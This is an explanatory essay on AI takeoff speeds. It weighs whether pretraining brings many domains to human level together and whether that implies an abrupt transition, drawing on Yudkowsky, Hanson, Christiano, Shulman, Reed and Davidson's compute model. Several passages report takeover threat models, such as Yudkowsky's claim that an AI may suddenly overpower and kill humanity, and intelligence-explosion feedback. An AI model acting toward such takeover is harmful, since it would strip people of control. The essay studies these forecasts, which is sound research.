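# Does broad pretraining bring AI to human level in many domains at once, and would that make the transition abrupt?

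## The dispute and the two claims in it

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google first train these models on a huge and varied body of writing. As the models have grown, their scores on tests of law, medicine, programming and many other subjects have risen together. Some people conclude that AI will reach human level in most intellectual work at about the same time, and that the transition will therefore be abrupt. Others see steady gains in the same record, with models passing human performance much earlier in some subjects than in others.

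The first view contains two claims. The simultaneity claim is that AI reaches human level in most cognitive domains within a narrow range of effective compute, which is roughly the amount of training computation adjusted for better methods. The abruptness claim is that AI's capabilities, or its effects on the world, change suddenly in calendar time. People often conflate the two, but inferring abruptness from simultaneity requires a further premise about how fast effective compute grows.

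### How one training run teaches many subjects

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. Then the process repeats. General pretraining for *ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026), an open model with about 7 billion parameters, covered roughly 4.2 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, computer code and mathematics.

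This procedure is the same for every subject. Learning some law helps a model predict court judgments, learning some chemistry helps it predict laboratory protocols, and learning how English and French correspond helps it predict a web page that has the same paragraph in both languages. All three kinds of document change the same parameters during the same run, so the model can improve at law, chemistry and translation together without separate training in each.

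Developers can watch this happen by testing saved copies of a model during training. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports such tests for an English and Italian model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam whose dozens of subjects include international law and college chemistry. Early copies scored about 25%, the score expected from guessing, and by the end of the third pretraining phase the score was about 55%. Over the same period, the model got steadily better at predicting both English and Italian text. In an English-French run in *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026), the translation score rose from 2.03 to 22.43 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. Accuracy on language-understanding questions generally rose during the same run.

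A rising average can hide differences between subjects, though. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), a fitted scaling curve accounts for 95% of the variation in accuracy on international law but only 40% on college chemistry.

Post-training trains a pretrained model further for particular behaviour or tasks. Developers show the model good answers to imitate, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. At this stage, scores in different subjects can easily move in different directions. When the ZGCM Team retrained one version of its model on a mixture that included worked reasoning, its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 43%, while MMLU fell from 72.6% to 70.0% and one programming test fell from 73.8% to 66.5%. The team warns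 that the two versions may have differed in other ways, so the reasoning data may not account for all of these changes.

Effective compute adjusts raw compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, to account for better methods that get the same result from fewer operations. For example, *ZGCM-1* estimates that four improvements together brought its model to a given prediction error about 4.2 times faster than an older recipe: a factor of 1.4 from a more efficient way of relating distant words, 1.5 from lower-precision arithmetic, 1.8 from a better rule for adjusting parameters and 1.1 from a change in the network's layout. A laboratory that adopted all four would have 4.2 times the effective compute on the same chips, an increase of about 0.6 orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). The figure is uncertain because it comes from multiplying separate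 estimates together. A stricter calculation would also leave out the 1.5, since faster arithmetic is not a better way of learning, and this would reduce the total to 2.8.

### Three views of takeoff

The argument about abruptness is older than language models. Takeoff usually means the period in which AI goes from limited to transformative ability, but writers disagree about where it starts and ends. Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, calls "fast" and "slow" takeoff very unclear concepts and would like people to rely on them less. The complaint is fair, and the only remedy is to say each time what an author is measuring.

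Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) traces the dispute to a 2008 blog debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky expects a sharp change near human-level generality. His favourite evidence is that human brains are similar to chimpanzee brains, though three or four times larger, yet humans reached the Moon and chimpanzees do not get a tenth of the way there. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he inferred that there are "ways to eat whole swaths of domains at once". He also said he mainly expects the economy to grow about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds. On this view, AI goes from having little economic effect to being able to overpower humanity, and the change may never appear in the growth statistics.

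Yudkowsky's argument does not require a sudden jump in the underlying technology. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* (2025), from the website for his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI to a nuclear pile. The reaction dies out if each neutron produces slightly less than one new neutron and runs away if it produces slightly more, and a little extra uranium may make the difference. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI will "probably" cross similar thresholds, but they admit that nobody knows where those thresholds lie. They add that their broader case for AI killing everyone would hold even without such thresholds.

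Hanson (2018), in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, argued from the general literature on innovation that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, so one team is unlikely to find a single advance that carries it far ahead. When Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that discarded all human knowledge of Go and then played better, Hanson answered that one large earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed. He also proposed that if progress in machine learning came from a few large advances to an unusual degree, the field's citations should be concentrated in fewer papers than in other fields. Hanson does expect rapid change once AI can replace most workers, but he expects it to be spread across the world, with no single system in front.

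Broad language models did not change Hanson's view much. In the later *Foom Update*, he granted that they performed impressively on a wide range of tasks, but noted that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best. So he still did not accept that one system would suddenly take off.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects continuous progress that may still be very fast. He argues that before anyone builds a remarkable system, someone will usually have built a slightly worse one that already matters. He answers the chimpanzee example by saying that evolution was not selecting for science or technology, whereas AI companies work directly on making their products useful. Still, Alexander reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

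Christiano defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%. World output now grows at a little under 3% a year, so it takes around 25 years to double. The four-year interval has to finish first because any year in which output doubles sits inside some four-year stretch in which output also doubles, so every takeoff would otherwise count as slow.

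Some histories that qualify as "slow" are fast by ordinary standards. Suppose growth runs at 10%, 15%, 25% and 40% in successive years, and output then doubles in the fifth. The first four years more than double output, so the condition holds. Yet within five years annual growth has risen from 10%, already unusually high, to 100%, and the economy has more than quadrupled.

The definition can also mislead in the other direction. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that AI might have no major effect on the economy until it is nearly transformative, even if the technology develops slowly. Suppose the rest of the economy stays at 100 units, while AI's output starts at 0.25 units and quadruples every year to 1, 4, 16, 64 and then 256. Total output then grows by about 1%, 3%, 12%, 41% and 117% in successive years. It rises by only 64% over the four years before the doubling year, so this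 counts as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test, even though AI's own output grew along a smooth exponential.

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, has a definition better suited to jumps in the technology itself. AI Impacts is a research group that studies the history of technology to learn about AI, and AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. A discontinuity occurs when one advance pushes some measure of progress well above the earlier trend. Its size is the number of years the extra progress would have taken at the earlier rate. If chess programs' ratings had been rising 40 points a year and a new program scored 200 points above the trend, the discontinuity would be five years. AI Impacts gives the example of a 2007 jump in computer chess of a bit over five years.

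By this standard, fast progress is not a discontinuity if it was fast all along. Jumps of more than about ten years of progress are rare. AI Impacts had verified around five in the history of technology, excluding measures that had previously been zero. Choosing the trend and the measure both take judgment. Yudkowsky would object to the choice of measure, because a quantity that looks smooth on a graph afterwards may not be one that anybody cared about at the time.

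### Together or staggered, gradual or sudden

Either claim can be true without the other. The table gives one imagined history for each combination. "Together" and "staggered" describe progress measured in effective compute, while "gradual" and "sudden" describe progress measured in calendar time.

| | Gradual | Sudden |
|---|---|---|
| **Together** | Models climb from novice to professional standard in law, chemistry, translation and accounting side by side, and pass it within one factor of ten of effective compute. Chips and electricity are scarce, so that factor of ten takes fifteen years. Every office hands over a few more tasks each year. | In spring the best model makes too many mistakes to work alone in almost any profession. A laboratory trains a successor with ten times the effective compute. By the next spring it matches professionals in most fields, and employers are closing whole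 departments. |
| **Staggered** | AI matches translators in year 1, bookkeepers in year 9, chemists in year 20 and trial lawyers in year 34, with a large increase in effective compute each time. Each profession adjusts before the next one has to. | AI research falls first. Medicine, law and engineering need up to a thousand times more effective compute, but automated researchers find better methods so quickly that the thousandfold gain takes fourteen months. |

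In the scenario with scarce chips, AI reaches human level in many domains at once, but the transition is gradual. The transition is abrupt in the scenario with automated researchers, even though AI reaches human level in different domains at different times. Evidence that test scores rise together therefore bears on whether AI will reach human level in many domains at once, but not on whether the transition will be abrupt.

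Yudkowsky expects AI to reach human level in many domains together and suddenly. Hanson's view is closest to staggered and gradual, though he thinks the last part will go quickly. Christiano's definition doesn't mention domains, so it only addresses whether the transition is sudden or gradual. Hanson drew a similar distinction in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019). He wrote that his own subject was lumpy innovation, and he took the engineer Eric Drexler's report on AI services to be about the lumpiness of tasks.

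Some published views also fit the table. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation, with *AI as Normal Technology*, in which inventions spread through products and adoption over decades. *AI 2027* describes a sudden transition and *AI as Normal Technology* a gradual one. An MIT study by Matthias Mertens, Neil Thompson and colleagues may fit "together and gradual". It found that AI's abilities rose steadily across thousands of work tasks, according to HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026).

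The line between gradual and sudden is partly a matter of taste. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander makes a comparison with the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still steep. He is discussing a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson that has AI going from 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Someone planning a career would call that sudden, even though a chart of AI progress might show no break.

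### Whose level is human level?

Both claims also need a standard for "human level", and writers use at least three: the average person, the average worker in the job, and the best expert. Most people cannot translate English into French at all, so a poor translation program already beats the average person, but it may be far worse than a working translator, let alone the best one. The crossing point is the effective compute, or the date, at which AI matches the human standard, so it depends on which standard is used.

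How far it moves is uncertain. A commenter under *Foom and Doom 1* made a rough estimate from AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess. The commenter estimated that ten times more compute improved its Go by 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill, and that the best human is about 4.5 standard deviations above the median player. On those numbers, going from the median player to the best takes 13 to 180 times more compute. For AI near the level of top humans, the commenter expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per factor of ten. If that rate held over the whole range, which is doubtful, the same improvement would take nearly four orders of magnitude more compute. The median Go player is also already a kind of practitioner, since most people do not play.

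Whether domains reach human level together can depend on which humans are the standard. In a hypothetical example, a model passes the average person at translation with 1 unit of effective compute and the best translator with 10,000. It passes the average person at driving with 5,000 units and the best driver with 20,000. The two crossing points are a factor of 5,000 apart if the standard is the average person, but only a factor of two apart if it is the best expert.

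Whole jobs add another difficulty because they need many skills, and AI reaches human level at a job only once its weakest skill is good enough. AI Impacts suggests that by the time a self-driving car is safe enough for the road in all conditions, it may be far better than any human at noticing bicycles. It would have reached human level at that skill long before it did at driving. The group adds that new technology seldom has to replace a person all at once, so a car that warns its driver about bicycles can change how people drive well before AI reaches human level at the whole job.

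## Arguments that most domains reach human level together

A job that needs many skills has to wait for the weakest one. If most jobs need the same few skills, many of them may be waiting for the same thing, and AI could then reach human level in all of them within a short stretch of effective compute. Laid out in full, this argument for simultaneity has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most cognitive tasks draw on a few shared abilities, such as following a long chain of reasoning or building on what other people have learned.
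2. Nobody can do a typical task well without having those abilities at close to human level.
3. Pretraining raises all of those abilities at once.
4. So, as effective compute grows, the number of tasks that AI does at human level stays low for a long time and then climbs steeply.

Suppose a single scale measures the shared abilities, a typical professional scores 100, and AI gains 10 points with every tenfold increase in effective compute. Suppose also that there are 1,000 tasks, each with a minimum score for doing it at human level. If the minimums are spread evenly from 90 to 100, AI goes from doing none of the tasks at human level to doing all of them with one tenfold increase in effective compute. If they are spread evenly from 20 to 100, that takes eight tenfold increases, each adding 125 tasks. AI's score rises at the same steady rate in both cases.

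The transition would be steep because of the premise that tasks need near-human ability. The premise about shared abilities explains why different subjects would reach human level at about the same point, and correlation studies test whether models' scores have such a common source. The argument depends less on pretraining than it may seem. Suppose almost every job needs both good reasoning and a memory that lasts for weeks, and memory lags far behind. AI would not be good enough at any of those jobs until its memory caught up, and then it would become good enough at all of them together.

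Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that "only a few underlying factors", such as the ability to process culture, let humans learn so many tasks so quickly. He argues that almost all tasks need near-human levels of these factors. Once AI has them, he expects it to start beating people at many tasks, so a graph of the number of tasks on which AI is superhuman will show a "lumpy" increase.

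Shah thinks people often use that graph to measure progress, but he dislikes it because it would reveal very little until AI was already close to human level. In the example with minimums from 90 to 100, the count would not change while the score rose from 10 to 90, which is eight of the nine orders of magnitude between 10 and 100. The climb at the end is steep partly because of what the graph counts, and how sudden it would be in calendar time depends on how fast effective compute grows.

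### One science after another

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended a stronger view in 2021. He thinks of general intelligence as one thing that somebody can invent at a particular time. He describes it as the ability to reason in long chains that steer a messy physical environment into a chosen state, and compares it to AlphaGo with the physical world in place of the Go board. He says the word "general" means that inventing it brings competence in particle physics, pharmacology and electrical engineering together.

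Bensinger also pointed out that we have not seen AI produce most of the progress in biochemistry while researchers tried for years, and failed, to get serious help from it in aerospace engineering. That might have happened if AI mastered one science after another. He thought it would be a mistake to conclude from programs such as AlphaZero and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that AI will master the sciences one by one.

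This evidence is weaker than it looks, because in 2021 AI did not produce most of the progress in any science, so there was no leading science for aerospace engineering to lag behind. The closest case was AlphaFold 2, a specialised program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which Yudkowsky described in his exchanges with Christiano as good enough to start replacing other methods. It did nothing for aerospace engineering. GPT-3 was broad, but it was far below professional standard in most of what it could write about. It is evidence that many subjects can improve together from a low level, but it doesn't settle whether they reach human level together.

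### Shulman's "additional miracle"

In the 2021 exchanges between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Bensinger was puzzled that people used the history of other technologies to predict AI. He said that an algorithm that can do human-level scientific reasoning without enormous amounts of compute is either within reach or not, and he didn't see how the growth of bridge lengths and ship sizes could help anyone determine which.

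The researcher Carl Shulman answered that this history is evidence about how ideas are distributed. With thousands or millions of people contributing, most progress, including in computer science, has come from many advances that roughly average out. Shulman does expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves the chips and software that produce better AI, but this feedback needs no exceptional discovery. He gives a much lower probability to a secret algorithm that brings a massive jump, has no weaker predecessors and appears just as the explosion is starting, which he calls a "separate, additional miracle".

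Bensinger replied that it would be no coincidence if general intelligence and the explosion came together, because the invention of general intelligence would set off the explosion. He argued that general reasoning about the physical world includes the ability to do AI research, for the same reason that humans can do it.

That is a good answer about the timing, but it doesn't explain why anyone should expect such a large jump. Another participant asked Bensinger whether it would be quite a coincidence for a new technology of general thought to appear just as AGI arrived, if AGI comes from scaling up existing systems. Bensinger said he would expect a leap even from a scaled-up GPT-3, once it could reason about messy physical environments at all. The participant then asked whether some systems could already do this badly. Bensinger said that a Tesla on Autopilot couldn't, and neither could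 MuZero, a program that learns games without being given the rules. He could see an argument for GPT-3, but he didn't think it was really doing it. A threshold is hard to use in forecasting if people can't agree on whether an existing system has passed it.

Someone could accept most of this argument, including Shulman's claim that there will be no secret algorithm, and still think that ordinary pretraining will bring most subjects to human level together. But Shulman also noted that AI had been passing human competence in many domains over decades, on hardware far less powerful than a brain. This counts against simultaneity, because it could not have happened if all tasks needed near-human general ability.

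Shah says "almost all" tasks, which allows for exceptions, and chess may be one. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Shulman expects a lot of economic value to come from AI that has worse general intelligence than people but makes up for it with other advantages, such as huge experience. For example, a model that reasons less well than a lawyer may still be better at finding precedents because it has read far more cases. The more exceptions like this there are, the wider the range of minimum scores, and the more gradually the number of tasks AI can do at human level will rise.

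Shulman also said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if there were "huge kinks" in graphs of models' error on programming or on problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The kinks would have to come from a local discovery with a much bigger effect than the Transformer (the network design behind modern language models), not from more compute or data. Yudkowsky agreed that such kinks were much more likely on his view than on Christiano's, but doubted that a discovery would have to be much bigger than the Transformer to cause them.

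### Humans and chimpanzees

The comparison with chimpanzees is the main evidence that a few abilities can be enough for many subjects. In Yudkowsky's version, a species needs to know nuclear physics, chemistry, metallurgy and more to build a nuclear power plant. Evolution selected our ancestors for skills such as chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, not for any of these subjects, yet the resulting brains could also do physics. Since evolution works by adding genes, and not very many of them, he concludes that some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must add a great many domains together.

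If this is right, it is good evidence for shared abilities and gives some support to the premise that tasks need near-human ability. In his exchanges with Christiano, Yudkowsky suggested that no other primate can drive a car with even ten times the accident rate of a human.

However, the comparison provides little evidence about pretraining. In 2021 Yudkowsky thought that GPT-3 had gained its abilities differently from humans, by memorising huge numbers of shallow, overlapping patterns. That made it better than a chimpanzee at many problems that can be put into text, but he thought it was less smart and less deeply general than a chimpanzee.

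Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, calls the chimpanzee comparison the best argument for fast takeoff, though he finds it weak. Groups of humans easily outcompete groups of chimpanzees, but evolution selects mostly for benefits to individuals, so the success of the group was almost a fluke. Evolution also doesn't select for skills that would help only much later. AI developers do aim at usefulness, so an AI at the chimpanzee stage would be nothing like a chimpanzee. Christiano thinks it would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else in 2018.

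Christiano disputes the idea that abilities are of little use until they are close to human level. His argument is compatible with the abilities being shared. A developer might build an AI that is a mediocre chemist, lawyer and engineer, sell all three services, and then improve them until they reach human level in the same year. So his reply is a reason to expect AI to have large effects before it reaches human level, but not a reason to expect it to reach human level in different subjects at different times.

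*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* is sceptical of the reply. The post pictures possible designs as a landscape with cliffs, where a small step sharply changes performance. If evolution's small steps produced a rapid rise in intelligence, there must be cliffs somewhere, whatever evolution was selecting for. Developers who aim at intelligence directly may be even more likely to find them, since common training methods look for the direction of fastest improvement. The post adds that researchers optimise for narrow stand-ins, such as skill at a particular game, rather than for intelligence itself. It concludes only that human evolution is weak evidence for sudden progress.

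One commenter suggested an explanation of the same history that involves no sudden jumps. Evolution may have started selecting strongly for intelligence only very late, and then made steady progress that looks sudden on an evolutionary timescale. Choosing between these accounts is difficult without knowing much more about what evolution selected for at each stage.

The jump may also have come from a change in how humans passed on knowledge. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* responds to the idea that AI's abilities will suddenly extend to many new domains while its safety training fails to keep up. He points out that in other species, what each generation learns is lost when it dies and only genetic changes pass on, whereas humans pass some of their learning to the next generation through culture.

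Small improvements in copying can then have large effects. If each attempt to pass on a skill succeeds with probability *p*, the skill reaches an average of 1/(1 − *p*) people in a chain, counting the first. That is 10 people at 90%, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Knowledge could therefore have started to accumulate quickly without a jump in individual intelligence.

This explanation fits Shah's view that processing culture is one of the few underlying factors. But it makes the evolutionary jump a poor guide to AI. Language models start with much of the knowledge humans have accumulated, so they can't repeat the jump humans made when they began to accumulate it.

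Shulman himself puts more weight on brain size than on new mental machinery when he interprets the biology. Brain mass grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power 1.6 in rodents and about 1.1 in primates. Ten times as many neurons would make a rodent's brain about 40 times heavier but a primate's only about 13 times heavier, so primates can fit in many more neurons. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human, but 98% of them are in the cerebellum, where they seem to help control the trunk. The human cortex has three times as many neurons as the elephant's.

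Shulman leans towards thinking that size, experience and what the brain finds rewarding explain most of the differences in intelligence, though he says the evidence doesn't cleanly show it. If he is right, humans became good at many things together because evolution scaled up a design that already existed. That would support the view that AI will reach human level in most domains together, and remove much of the reason to expect a secret algorithm.

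### The case for staggered arrival

Hanson rejects an earlier step in the argument. He thinks competence consists mostly of very many separate pieces of knowledge and method, so no small set of abilities is enough to acquire the rest. In Yudkowsky's summary of this view, AI will have to duplicate all the work done by human civilisation, which is hard and therefore slow. If Hanson is right, different subjects would reach human level at different times, as developers supplied the pieces each one needs.

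In most disciplines, if you divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the results fall on nearly the same curve. Hanson's citation test for machine learning relies on this pattern, and he expected recent machine learning to fall close to the curve too. He later noticed that the test could fail if citations depend only on how a discovery ranks within its field, because the biggest discovery in every field would then get about the same share, however big it was. Hanson thought this unlikely, but suggested that data on the value of patents might be more directly relevant.

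Even a clear result would be little evidence on whether domains reach human level together, because the test measures the size of discoveries and Shah's argument is about the number of tasks. Many small discoveries can raise ability smoothly and still take it past the minimum for many tasks in a short time. Similarly, many separate improvements toward the atomic bomb each left the explosive yield at zero, until the first working bomb yielded around 20 kilotons.

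Pretraining also weakens the link between Hanson's view of knowledge and his view of timing. Even if competence consists of a great many separate pieces, as he argues, a model can learn a large number of them in one pretraining run. Performance could therefore improve across subjects at the same time even if they shared no abilities, though only where the relevant knowledge is in the training data.

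*The Goodhart Singularity* (Tom Reed, 2026) argues against the idea that AI companies could automate AI research and then quickly get superintelligence in every field without leaving the data centre. Reed thinks AI gets good at what it has a chance to practise, and that companies lack the data to let it practise most kinds of work.

Pretraining data usually contains descriptions of a task, or advice about it, but no record of somebody doing it step by step. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games of chess. Programming is an exception because the work itself is text. He suggests imagining how slowly AI would have learned to program if the internet had never existed, and thinks most other work is in roughly that position now.

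Reed argues that methods that learn more from less data won't help where the relevant data doesn't exist. He is also doubtful about simulated practice, because an AI may not be able to tell whether it has done well at a task it doesn't yet understand. Even in programming, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automated graders accept on one popular test. Some information, such as what customers will buy, doesn't exist until somebody offers them a real product. So he expects AI to learn most other work by doing it in the real economy, which would be slow and expensive.

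This is mainly an argument against the premise that a few shared abilities are enough. Reed rejects the idea that AI is accumulating a single general intelligence, and points out that models can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without being close to practising law. He also quotes the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang, who says "We used to get bundles of capabilities with each scale" but that researchers now have to work to unlock each one. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for reinforcement learning, describes an engineer spending a week on each environment to fix a single observed failure. But Wang concedes that scaling once brought many abilities together, which fits the premise about pretraining quite well. The piecemeal progress that Reed describes comes mostly from post-training.

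The bar exam example is also less decisive than Reed suggests. Shah could say that legal practice needs an ability the exam doesn't test, such as keeping track of a case for months, and that AI falls short in many other professions because it lacks the same ability. People also start most jobs with little practice and learn as they go. An AI that learned on the job as quickly as a person could enter many professions at about the same time, even without prior data from any of them.

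Reed doubts that researchers could develop such a learning method without a diverse set of real problems to test it on. That seems true, but researchers might not need problems from every profession. A commenter similarly suggests that companies could collect data from industries where AI is easy to deploy, and that this might be enough for their models to start generalising well, possibly in a sudden step. Reed describes his claim about missing data as partly a guess.

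If Reed is right, AI should reach human level first in work that leaves a detailed record, such as programming, and later in work that companies can learn about only by doing it. If Shah is right, an improvement in one lagging ability should bring AI to human level in many kinds of work at once, including some it has hardly practised.

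## What simultaneous crossing implies when compute grows smoothly

Reed and Shah disagree about how much more effective compute some kinds of work need than others. Converting that difference into years also requires knowing how fast effective compute grows, and a simple model shows how the two combine.

### A model with two numbers

Take a large set of tasks, and write down the effective compute at which AI first does each one at human level, as a power of ten. Suppose these exponents follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. If *s* is 0.5, about two thirds of the tasks lie within a single factor of ten. If *s* is 2, the same two thirds stretch over a factor of 10,000. Suppose also that effective compute starts at 10 to the power *x* and grows by *g* orders of magnitude a year. After *t* years, the share of tasks that AI has passed is

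F(t) = Φ((x + gt − m) / s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations from the mean. The share reaches 20% when the expression in the outer brackets equals −0.84, and 99% when it equals 2.33. Effective compute has to grow by 3.17*s* orders of magnitude in between, which takes

T = 3.17 s/g years.

The end point is 99% because a bell curve has no upper limit, so the model never quite reaches 100%.

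| Spread of crossing points | g = 1 | g = 1.5 | g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.5 | 1.6 years | 1.1 years | 0.5 years |
| s = 2 | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |

These numbers are illustrative, and the two values of *s* are invented, but there are real estimates of *g*. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from cheaper hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from better algorithms. They round the result down to tenfold growth a year, which is *g* = 1. They call this conservative, but add that the true rate could be much larger or smaller. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in training compute for the largest models at about 5 times a year and improvement in algorithms at 2 to 6 times, which gives a *g* between 1 and 1.5. The gain from algorithms is the least certain part. *A Rosetta Stone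 for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6 times a year. For the models with the best algorithms, its estimate is about 9 times, with a range from 3 to 40. Even 40 times, combined with fivefold growth in compute, would only bring *g* to 2.3.

The curve is continuous in every case. It is steepest at the mean, where AI passes new tasks at a rate of 0.4*g*/*s* of the total per year. With *g* = 1, that is 80 percentage points a year for the narrow spread (*s* = 0.5) and 20 for the wide one (*s* = 2). A true jump would require every task to have the same crossing point, or effective compute itself to jump. A narrow spread also gives less warning. Going from 1% of tasks to 20% takes about nine months with the narrow spread and three years with the wide one.

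The bell shape is only a simplifying assumption. If many tasks require the same missing ability, as Shah's argument suggests, their crossing points will cluster and the curve will have a steep stretch in the middle of a more gradual climb.

### Releases, new algorithms and AI-driven research

The public sees progress only when a company releases a model. With *g* = 1 and a release every six months, each model has about 3.2 times the effective compute of the last. If *s* is 0.5, a release whose increase in compute is centered on the mean raises the share of tasks at human level from 31% to 69%. If *s* is 2, the share rises from 45% to 55%. So with a narrow spread, customers could see a large step even though effective compute grew smoothly.

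A new algorithm is different because it can raise effective compute all at once. To take AI from 20% of tasks to 99% in a single step, it would have to multiply effective compute by 38 if *s* is 0.5, and by about two million if *s* is 2. The four improvements in ZGCM-1 together multiplied it by an estimated 4.2. Genewein and colleagues also attribute most past efficiency gains to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs.

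But algorithms and raw compute may not be independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured improvement in algorithms may come from larger compute budgets, since some methods improve efficiency more in larger training runs. If so, a slowdown in chip supply would reduce *g* both directly and by shrinking the gains from algorithms. Growth can also speed up. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that effective compute would grow faster in 2026 than in 2025, partly because of a large increase in training compute.

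AI-driven research could make *g* rise as AI improves. Suppose *g* starts at 1 and doubles every two years. The wide spread then takes 3.4 years instead of 6.3, while the narrow one takes 1.3 instead of 1.6. Acceleration shortens the wide spread more because it has longer to build up.

In Tadepalli's (2026) model, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, such acceleration has a close to even chance of sustaining itself. The model holds the number of chips and human researchers fixed. AI can contribute more by becoming able to do more of the tasks in AI research, or by doing more work per chip on the tasks it already does. Both have to improve fast enough for the acceleration to continue. If AI only becomes more efficient, the remaining human tasks hold research back, and if it only becomes more capable, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

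Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return on research that has to exceed 1. The estimate is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of the simulations. The calculation ignores shortages of compute for training runs and experiments, which could prevent an explosion even when both conditions hold. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) instead examines acceleration through AI's skill at choosing research directions and experiments. In 38% of simulations with one author's settings, that skill alone makes each doubling of research speed take less time than the last.

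### Davidson's model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) developed this reasoning much further. Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them, weighting tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year. Both thresholds concern what AI could do if people used it, so the actual effects might come later. Davidson admits that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary. He thought that a few isolated successes, such as driving, could account for 5%, and that by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

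The effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute the AI at the end of this period takes to train than the AI at the start. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation.) Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times, and he considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. In the small model, a gap of four orders of magnitude between 20% and 99% would mean an *s* of about 1.3.

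He starts with an upper limit on the gap between the compute needed for 20% of cognitive tasks and for all of them. His median guess was that an AI able to do all of them would need 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He also thought that about 10²⁷ FLOP, 300 times the largest training run at the time, would not be enough for 20%. The gap should therefore be less than nine orders of magnitude.

Several rough comparisons narrow the range. GPT-3 took about 300 times more training compute than GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that crossing the gap might need two more increases of that size, or about five orders of magnitude. Trends in benchmark scores also suggested that language models would solve some tests with about four orders of magnitude less compute than others, and real jobs vary more than tests do. If AI can learn 20% of tasks by practising on ten-second problems but needs month-long problems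 for the rest, the difference in length alone adds about five orders of magnitude.

Evidence from human brain size suggests a smaller gap. In people, a 10% larger brain is associated with about 5 extra IQ points. Davidson extrapolates "heroically" to about 120 extra points for a brain ten times larger, which seems enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger might need 100 times more training compute, which suggests a gap of two orders of magnitude. The gap would also be smaller if companies found it hard to hand over only part of a job, because AI would then be of little use until it could do nearly the whole job.

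Davidson converts the gap into years by adding up the growth rates of algorithm quality, computation per dollar, and spending on the largest training run. Human investment alone raises effective compute by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, then by 0.4 once a single training run can't take a larger share of the world's chips. At an average of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, growth of four orders takes eight years.

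In a fuller simulation with more delays, takeoff takes about 12 years without help from AI. Davidson then adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. At each step, the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. AI takes over those tasks in hardware research, software research and the wider economy, which leads to better chips, better algorithms and more money for the next training run. Automating half the tasks in research would at least double its output, because people could concentrate on the other half, though the tasks left to people would still limit the total. The feedback makes takeoff about 2.5 times faster, reducing it from 12 years to five.

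Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with varied inputs, and the median takeoff was about three years. This is shorter than five years partly because the median gap in these runs was 3.3 orders of magnitude, and partly because in some runs AI research was easier to automate than other work.

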